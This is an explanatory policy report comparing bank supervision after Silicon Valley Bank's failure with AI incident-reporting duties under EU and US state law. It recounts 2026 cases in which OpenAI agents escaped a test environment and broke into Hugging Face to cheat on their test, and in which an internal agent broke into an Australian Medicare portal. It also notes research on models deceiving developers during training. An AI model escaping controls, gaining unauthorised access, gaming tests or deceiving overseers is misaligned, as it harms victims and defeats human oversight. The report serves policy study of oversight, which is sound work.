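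Consultation has benefits too. In November 2024 GAO criticised the FDIC for having no formal process to make sure it consulted its examination teams and other relevant staff before making important decisions.

### Legal procedure is slower than the hazard

Supervisors had been preparing the memorandum for almost seven months when SVB collapsed, less than two days after the bank's announcement. They had decided on 1 November 2022 to downgrade its rating for interest rate risk but had not sent the letter by 10 March. They had also postponed a full examination of that risk until the third quarter of 2023. No ordinary procedure could have kept up with the run, and a bank is entitled to some chance to respond before the government restricts its business.

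The hazard at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) built up much more slowly than the run. SVB had breached its long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Supervisors could also have acted faster. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and its own tests showed that it did not. The Fed concluded that supervisors should have ordered the board to raise cash immediately. Instead, they accepted management's description of the gap as an "operational shortfall". Supervisors had enough time and legal power to act, so most of the delay came from their own judgement about how serious the problem was and how much proof they needed.

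### Rules that force action

One remedy is to remove some of that judgement. Under a US system called prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories by capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must impose harsher measures. For example, they can make a bank replace its directors, or close it if its capital gets low enough.

Prompt corrective action has a poor record. GAO found that it had not met its goal of preventing widespread losses to the insurance fund, because capital often falls only after other signs of trouble. At the end of 2022, SVB's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for similar banks, and Signature's was 10%. Neither bank was close to triggering the rule, and their failures cost the fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Correia and colleagues find that regulators rarely issue orders under the rule,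 even to banks that later fail.

The rule also leaves more room for judgement than it seems to. A bank's capital depends on how much it expects to lose on its loans, and examiners can require it to report larger losses. Banks are more likely to correct their accounts after an examination, especially one by federal examiners. A lenient examiner can therefore delay the trigger without breaking any rule.

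GAO has argued since 2011 for triggers based on other signs, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. In 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring them. FDIC officials thought such triggers would cost little to introduce, but warned that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. Fed officials objected to strict criteria for escalation because examiners need freedom to deal with new risks. That concern is sensible, but the criteria could set a minimum and still let examiners go beyond it.

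Regulators have moved slowly towards firmer rules. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to write rules for early intervention at large banks. The Fed proposed some in 2012 but never finished them. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider escalating any serious concern that a bank has left uncorrected for a full examination cycle. At Signature Bank, this requirement would have prompted a discussion in 2019, though not necessarily any action.

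SVB's failure shows how hard it is to choose a trigger. A rule based on the 30-day stress test would have forced action about seven months before the failure. But SVB calculated the result itself, and in October 2022 it changed two assumptions that together cut its projected cash needs by about $13 billion. The share of uninsured deposits would have been harder to adjust, but it would have flagged some sound banks, so it would work best as a trigger for a small step like the test loan.

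A threshold can also discourage earlier action. Stricter supervision began at $100 billion in assets, and supervisors held back as SVB approached that size because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. The new supervisory team then needed months to learn about the bank, whose controls were already inadequate for its size.

More recently, *The Fed Is Cutting Bank Oversight. Critics See Risks* (Smith and Cowley, 2025) reports that the Fed is cutting staff and easing its oversight. Fewer examiners might focus better on financial risks, as the House witness wanted, but they will have less time to follow up on what they find.

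### What better data could have changed

Reporting the same figures more often would probably have made little difference at SVB. The bank's regular filings already showed its uninsured deposits and unrealised losses, and supervisors also had its internal stress tests. Such warning signs are common among failing banks. *Failing Banks*, a study by Correia, Luck and Verner of US banks from 1863 to 2024, found that simple figures from published accounts predict failures well.

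Supervisors knew much less about how SVB's depositors would behave. Many of the depositors were start-ups backed by the same investors, who talked to one another and could tell the companies they funded to move their money. Data on those connections might have shown that the deposits could all leave at once. SVB assumed that much of the outflow in a crisis would come after the first 30 days, and Fed reviewers were only beginning to challenge this in early 2023. A worst-case test moved another $27 billion of withdrawals into the first month, which was still less than depositors withdrew or tried to withdraw in two days.

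Knowing how quickly SVB could borrow would also have helped supervisors. The bank owned plenty of bonds but could not move them to the discount window fast enough to borrow against them. A supervisor who discovered this in 2022 could have made SVB pledge more of them in advance, whereas an hourly feed of withdrawals on 9 March would only have shown the run as it happened.

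## What must AI developers report now, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Federal Reserve supervisors could read Silicon Valley Bank's internal reports long before the bank failed. Officials who oversee AI depend much more on what developers tell them. The EU and three US states have passed laws requiring companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, to report serious incidents.

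In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, carried out two break-ins. Agents are AI systems that do long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The Australian government did not hear about one of the break-ins for 83 days, largely because OpenAI took weeks to notice it.

### The duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both applied when the break-ins happened. The California column below follows the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

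| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training took more than 10^25 calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations |
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical safety incident, which usually means death, injury or catastrophic damage |
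| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from public records requests |
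| What can happen next | The Commission can demand information, test the model, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | The office reviews reports and can pass them on; the attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |

The AI Act doesn't set a number of days. The 2-to-15-day range comes from a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code gives a company five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

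Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as their own noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the incident but would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI did not formally report a separate incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

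The AI Office can request information from companies without waiting for a report. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, the office can run its own evaluation of the model. It can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year.

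California defines its trigger more precisely. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

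A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An agent breaking into a company and copying its confidential files would not normally have to be reported, unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous.

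SB 53 also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule". The summaries give the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use. But they can cover only dangers that the developer has looked for, and SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to change or stop anything.

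*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. It still concludes that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and it lists the sorting of incident reports among the choices the state has to make. (One of its authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another at Anthropic.)

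### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit the SEC set for large hedge fund advisers. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors could help with reporting by finding incidents that a developer missed.

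Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met him in Washington and backed self-regulation over government oversight, Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reported. They signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

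Several measures are before Congress, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. The advocacy group ARI offers its own plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, report any material change within four business days, and report safety incidents promptly. A government team would examine each developer continuously, as the Fed does with the largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank had a team like that and still failed, so ARI's plan would depend heavily on the team's willingness to act.

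Calls for a federal incident database predate the break-ins. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, said the government typically learned about AI failures from the press. She proposed mandatory reports for events such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary ones for near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that sweeping mandates can produce information that isn't very useful, and that reports might expose companies to lawsuits. He preferred to focus on critical incidents.

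Thierer's worry is reasonable, since some Form PF questions drew poor answers. But California had already limited mandatory reporting to critical incidents, and its threshold excluded the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Two break-ins

The table gives the main dates for the two incidents. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
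| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| Who detected it | OpenAI, in a review of past activity | Hugging Face |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were involved | By 12 August | 20 July |
| First known notice to an authority | 10 September | Late July |
| First dated protective step | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline | 20 July: OpenAI moves to contain its agents |

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

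OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

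Services Australia classed the incident as low impact and treated it mainly as a security fault to verify and repair. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. By then the portal had been offline for four days. One of the minister's staff had suggested telling the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

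OpenAI took 83 days to notify the Australian government of the break-in, and the government took another five to protect the portal, which stayed online with the same weakness for all 88 days. The government could certainly have handled the email faster, but most of the delay was OpenAI's. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. There was no evidence that the agent kept its access after the break-in, so an earlier warning would mainly have reduced the time in which somebody else could have found the weakness.

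Australia had no AI law requiring OpenAI to report the incident. A briefing for the minister stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI was testing its agents with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that should have been isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

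On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about its incident before making it public. Anthropic had done the same with break-ins by its own models at three organisations, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Both notices came before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The officials did not give the date of either notice, so their account does not show whether OpenAI met the code's five-day limit.

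### Which duties applied

State officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in SB 53, so California's duty to report did not apply (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the law's drafters had worried about, but it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that the law's deception trigger applied, since the agents escaped OpenAI's controls during a test that was not meant to provoke this. The state would still have to accept that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

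The Medicare break-in would have been even harder to fit under SB 53. California would also have been an odd place to report it. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not list foreign governments or the organisation that was attacked, so even a report filed on time might never have reached Services Australia.

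European law comes closer to covering the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be. Unreleased models are a likely problem, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies have put on the EU market. The Act may therefore not have covered the Medicare case, in which an internal agent broke into an Australian website.

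### What a shorter deadline would have changed

Suppose that each deadline had applied to both incidents anyway. Every clock would have started when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved, which was 12 August at the latest for Medicare and 20 July for Hugging Face. The last possible dates for a report would have been:

| Deadline | Medicare | Days after break-in | Hugging Face | Days after break-in began |
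|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 12 August | 54 | 20 July | 9 |
| 48 hours (proposed in California) | 14 August | 56 | 22 July | 11 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 57 | 23 July | 12 |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 59 | 25 July | 14 |
| 15 days (California now) | 27 August | 69 | 4 August | 24 |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach before it emailed Services Australia. California's present 15-day deadline would have cut that wait by 14 days, and a 48-hour deadline would have cut it by 27.

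But even an immediate report would have come 54 days after the break-in, because nobody had noticed it before then. Shortening California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would save at most 13 days and would not reduce the 54-day delay in detection. US drug companies' 15-day deadline for reporting side effects has the same limitation.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can also reward a company for not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and that discovery would have started the countdown to any deadline that applied. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have missed no deadline. A company could also claim that it discovered an incident only when it had confirmed every detail, not when an employee first recorded it.

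Counting the reporting deadline from the break-in would not solve this. With a 48-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 21 June, more than seven weeks before it is known to have discovered the breach. OpenAI would have broken the law by missing the deadline, and Services Australia would not have learned of the breach any sooner.

### Finding incidents sooner

OpenAI itself has proposed a more direct remedy. It wants California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Failing to monitor would then be a violation in itself. The proposal would probably cover both break-ins, although it is not certain that the Medicare agent was in a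 test or training run.

OpenAI has an interest in shaping the rules that will bind it, and its proposal does not address agents that customers are already using. The proposal would also need a limit on the time between reviews of a company's records, because a company that reviewed them once a year could claim to be monitoring them. Continuous checks would be expensive across billions of runs, but a developer could start with runs in which the agent had internet access.

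Outsiders also detect incidents. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, and independent researchers documented the activity on DseWiki. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, though the Office of Emergency Services has to review only reports from developers. The EU has an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Its general complaints tool doesn't cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers. A company whose only connection to a model is that an agent attacked it may be the first to know about an incident, but none of these channels clearly suits it.

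But victims often can't identify the attacker. Hugging Face could see an intrusion, but OpenAI had the records that connected it to particular agents. An authority that received an early report from the victim could ask every frontier developer to check its records for the same dates. That might have saved a few days in July. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal break-in, because Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI.

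More cases may emerge as developers review their models' past activity. In late September OpenAI was still doing so and expected to notify more organisations, according to CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports*. OpenAI said most of what it had found was routine research, some of it on public government websites. As with drug side effects, an increase in reports would partly reflect closer scrutiny.

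### California's planned changes

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the break-ins by ordering state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That requirement would address the gap that left Hugging Face outside the law's scope.

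The recommendations came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that they would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. SB 53 gives officials no such power to act on what they learn. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These testers could discover incidents sooner if they had access to records of what agents had done as well as the models.

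Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that same week over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit gives developers a reason to prevent break-ins, but it may also make them more cautious about what they report, as Thierer had warned.

Newsom leaves office soon and wants the legislature to pass his bills within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These should provide the first official figures under any of the state laws. They will combine the incidents and leave out names, and under the present threshold they may not count the Hugging Face break-in.

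## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The laws requiring AI developers to report incidents followed several years of proposals, most of which copied an older system from drug safety, the registers of dangerous materials, or banking. AI has one clear advantage over these precedents because very few companies build the most capable models. A serious disadvantage is that an AI authority has no equivalent of a central bank's power to calm a crisis without knowing who caused it.

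### What each proposal borrows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that draws on aviation, healthcare and finance. Developers would tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how people use their models. They would share information about dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own. The framework assumes that the officials who receive the reports can understand them and keep them secret, and that they have the legal authority and independence to act. The paper acknowledges that governments would need considerable time and talent to meet these conditions.

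A second proposal from the same year, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), used the Select Agent Program as a precedent, along with registers of drugs, nuclear materials and chemicals. Developers would register each qualifying model before its public release. The entry would include the model's size, training data, test results and security, and the developer would confirm or update it twice a year. Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

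The register would be much weaker than the rules for pathogens. McKernon and colleagues ruled out licensing, whereas US officials can refuse to let a laboratory hold anthrax. The duty to register would also begin only at public release, so the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal might never have been registered.

The US government adopted neither plan. Kolt and colleagues had hoped to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily share models with federal evaluators and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

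Later proposals relied less on registering models. In a 2025 conference paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined 11 incident-reporting systems, most of them for medicine, transport and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser ones voluntarily. They prefer event reports to periodic self-assessments because a company has less freedom in describing something that has already happened. To encourage honesty, they would protect companies that report promptly, except in cases of wilful negligence. They cite a NASA-run aviation system that shields people who report safety problems from some penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate.

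Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Their precedents are finance and insurance, where many rules depend on a firm's size. They argue that a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does. They think AI is more like banking. In their sample wording, the rules would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities and the tests it had run, and report separately when it made an especially risky decision. The rules could also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a research secret.

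Continuous supervision takes the banking model further. A team of officials would follow each developer all year, with the right to question staff, read internal records and repeat safety tests. ARI's plan for federal legislation includes such a team. Open-ended questions are harder for a company to prepare for than a standard form. But officials who spend years with one company can come to share its outlook, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted late despite ample access.

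### The case against wide reporting duties

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that disclosure works best when the people who receive it can understand it, verify it and do something with it. They doubt that AI disclosures would often meet these conditions. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also collaborated on the registry proposal.)

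Two examples show how a simple duty to report can fail. Sponsors of US clinical trials must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Similarly, a 2020 order required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with known uses published a list, and the border agency at first left out its face-scanning system.

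The clinical trials are the more worrying precedent for AI, because any developer can miss deadlines if it expects no penalty. The agencies struggled partly because they disagreed about what counts as AI, whereas a frontier developer knows which large models it has trained.

Guha and colleagues also warn that lengthy paperwork for each release could delay updates that fix a model's faults. But they expect that a system for reporting harmful events would teach regulators a lot about which uses of AI do the most damage. They also cite research in which compulsory disclosure led hedge funds to improve their internal governance, which made their reports more accurate, a benefit even if no official acts on a filing.

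Adam Thierer prefers reporting only critical incidents, and Gailmard and colleagues would also start with a narrow list. They disagree mainly about what belongs on it. A list based on the type of event, rather than the amount of damage, might satisfy both. For example, "An agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" is a narrow trigger that would apply even if nobody had died.

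Thierer was also concerned about lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied in Bloomberg Government that a company could use its participation in a reporting system to show a court that it had acted reasonably. This would help a company that had learned from earlier incidents, but probably not one whose report described its negligence. Legal protection for prompt reports would reassure companies more, but would make it somewhat harder for the people they harm to win in court.

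### A handful of companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the US has five to ten frontier developers. By comparison, almost 4,000 advisers file Form PF, and 230 organisations are registered to hold select agents. In an emergency, an AI authority could question every developer several times a day, as the FCA did with LDI managers. It could also tailor its questions to each company instead of using one form for all.

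Evasion is also easier to spot when there are few companies. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small industry. Bank regulators also already have tests for whether several firms are under common control.

The small number of AI developers also has drawbacks. The SEC can publish statistics on thousands of funds without exposing any of them, but a total for five developers would let each one make a good guess about its rivals. An AI authority might therefore publish very little, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it acted on its data. It would also have few past failures to learn from. Researchers can test warning signs for bank failures on records going back to 1863, but nobody can estimate how often a worrying report from an AI developer comes before a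 disaster.

### Nothing to measure in tonnes or doses

AI has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, while regulators in other fields have quantities they can use. The EU's chemicals register covers substances that a firm makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's leverage, and vaccine officials can divide the number of clotting cases by the number of doses.

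Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing power that went into training to decide which AI models to regulate. In September 2024, OpenAI released a small model called o1-mini that did better than many larger models at maths and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 calculations that California's lawmakers had proposed. Related models also gave better answers when they had more computing time per question, so the same model could become more capable without further training. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

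Even the amount of computing is open to interpretation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. Two honest developers could answer differently, much as advisers did when Form PF didn't make clear how to report feeder funds. Using a spending threshold to decide which companies must report largely avoids this problem. But a company's budget is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, so officials would still struggle to understand the reports.

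Incident counts are also hard to interpret without figures on use. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that people trust flying because the government knows how safe it is per mile. Suppose developer A reports 40 attempted break-ins by its agents over 200 million tasks, and developer B reports 10 over 5 million tasks. A reported four times as many attempts, but B's rate was ten times as high, at 2 per million tasks compared with A's 0.2.

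Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage figures as an unsolved problem. It should be easier to solve for models that a developer runs itself than for drugs, because the developer has records of both the incidents and the tasks. Officials would still need a common definition of a task, since a task might take anywhere from a minute to a week.

### Models that change, and tests that mislead

Financial regulators adopted major changes to Form PF in February 2024, and advisers will not have to comply until July 2027 at the earliest. Developers can release several generations of AI models in that time. Even a register that developers update every six months could become outdated between updates. Guha and colleagues point out that developers and users can make a released model more capable with extra training, better instructions or additional software. A model that was below the threshold when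 its developer checked may cross it later.

Under a model-based rule, somebody has to decide whether a modified system counts as a new model. The company-level reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would avoid that decision, because a company would report on everything it is training, storing or offering to customers. The questions on the form would still go out of date. A form written in 2023 would probably have included many questions about chatbots and few about thousands of agents working together.

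AI tests also have a weakness that laboratory inspections don't, because an AI model may behave differently in a test, while anthrax grows the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers during training to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers disagreed about what those experiments implied for ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided more direct evidence that test results can be unreliable, because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on the test they were taking.

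Test results can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. According to Guha and colleagues, a model may score well because its training data contained the test questions. They add that a developer could subtly alter a model so that it keeps its abilities but fails a test that would bring it under regulation. Officials should therefore check test results against other records, much as Archegos's banks should have checked its statements about its portfolio. The best records for this are probably logs of what agents did in real use. OpenAI, for example, discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing past activity.

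Developers may also have an incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities if finding one would bring them under stricter rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold removes part of this incentive, since a company above it has to report whatever its tests find. A company might still avoid testing if it had to hand over the results. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this, and the best answer is probably to require the tests as well as the report.

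### Trade secrets and open models

Officials who receive Form PF already handle valuable secrets, so confidentiality alone is a weak objection to AI reporting. But a leak from an AI report could do harm for longer, because a better training method could help a rival company or a foreign government for years, while information about a fund's positions loses value as the fund trades.

To limit the damage, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share details of how they build their models only with the government. They admit that commercially sensitive information is hard to separate from safety information, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a selling point. Public records laws could also expose what developers tell the government. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that stock analysts use US freedom of information requests to improve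 their forecasts for healthcare companies. California has exempted its incident reports from such requests. Officials can also reduce the risk by asking for less information. For example, a report that an AI agent broke into a government website doesn't need to describe the model's design.

Open models are a more fundamental problem for the comparison. When a company lets anyone download a model's weights, people can run and modify the model on their own computers. The developer can report the tests it did before release, but it usually can't see what happens afterwards. A drug, by contrast, normally has a manufacturer that must pass on reports of serious side effects and can stop selling it.

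In a 2024 paper, Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, far too many for officials to examine. Most were surely harmless, but Gailmard and colleagues note that people who adapt a model can weaken its safeguards, even by accident. Users could report problems voluntarily, as doctors do with side effects, although doctors' reports miss most of them. Someone using a model for crime would have no more reason to report it than Jia Bei Zhu had to register his laboratory in Reedley.

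Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. For an open model, the developer's last chance to send officials a useful warning is before release.

### What could an AI authority do in an emergency?

The Federal Reserve in 2020 and the Bank of England in 2022 calmed bond markets by buying bonds, without needing to know exactly who was in trouble. This worked because the markets were short of buyers and a central bank can create money to buy bonds itself. An AI authority has nothing similar to supply, so it would have to stop a system, isolate it or warn people about it. The speeds in this table are rough estimates and assume that officials have the necessary legal powers.

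| Emergency step | Possible speed | What officials need to know first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a developer block one account or stop one group of agents | Minutes to hours | Which account or agents are responsible | The attacker may open another account |
| Order a developer to switch off a model | Hours | Which model is responsible | Copies that others have downloaded or stolen keep running |
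| Have a data centre shut down certain computers | Hours | Where the model is running | The computers may be abroad |
| Warn possible victims and issue software fixes | Hours to days | Which weakness is under attack | Some organisations respond slowly |
| Suspend all frontier models | Hours | Very little | Everyone who relies on them loses service |

A developer could shut down a model it runs itself as quickly as a central bank can start buying bonds. The Bank of England began buying UK government bonds five days after the mini-budget. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model, and California may soon be able to order an emergency shutdown.

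Warnings and software fixes come closest to what central banks did, because once a weakness is repaired, no attacker can exploit it. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched a pilot programme in 2022 that notified more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. But a software fix would not help if someone were using a model to develop a biological weapon.

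Suspending every frontier model would also require little information, but it would be very disruptive. The Bank's purchases helped almost everyone in the gilt market, whereas a general suspension would cut off hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Officials would probably hesitate to order one on uncertain evidence, just as bank supervisors hesitate to restrict a profitable bank.

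Advance data is therefore more valuable for AI than for finance in emergencies where the less disruptive steps require knowing whose system to act against. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the Hugging Face attackers until a week after the break-in ended. Until then, even an authority with every power in the table would not have known whose agents to stop. If any of six developers might have been responsible, it would have had to shut down all six or wait.

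A current list of each developer's active models, including internal ones, would have helped more with that choice than quarterly figures on spending or model size, which would not have resolved it. The list would have been especially useful if it showed which agents could reach the internet and gave an emergency contact reachable at night. The developer would also need to be able to trace suspicious activity to a particular group of agents within hours. Officials could test this ability in advance with a drill, much as the Fed could have asked Silicon Valley Bank to take out a test loan.

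Once a dangerous model's weights are public or stolen, data collected in advance is much less useful. Officials could learn from a register who built the model and what it can do, which might help them choose defences, but they could not recall the copies. They would need the information before the release, and the power to delay the release. The June 2026 executive order does not give federal officials that power.
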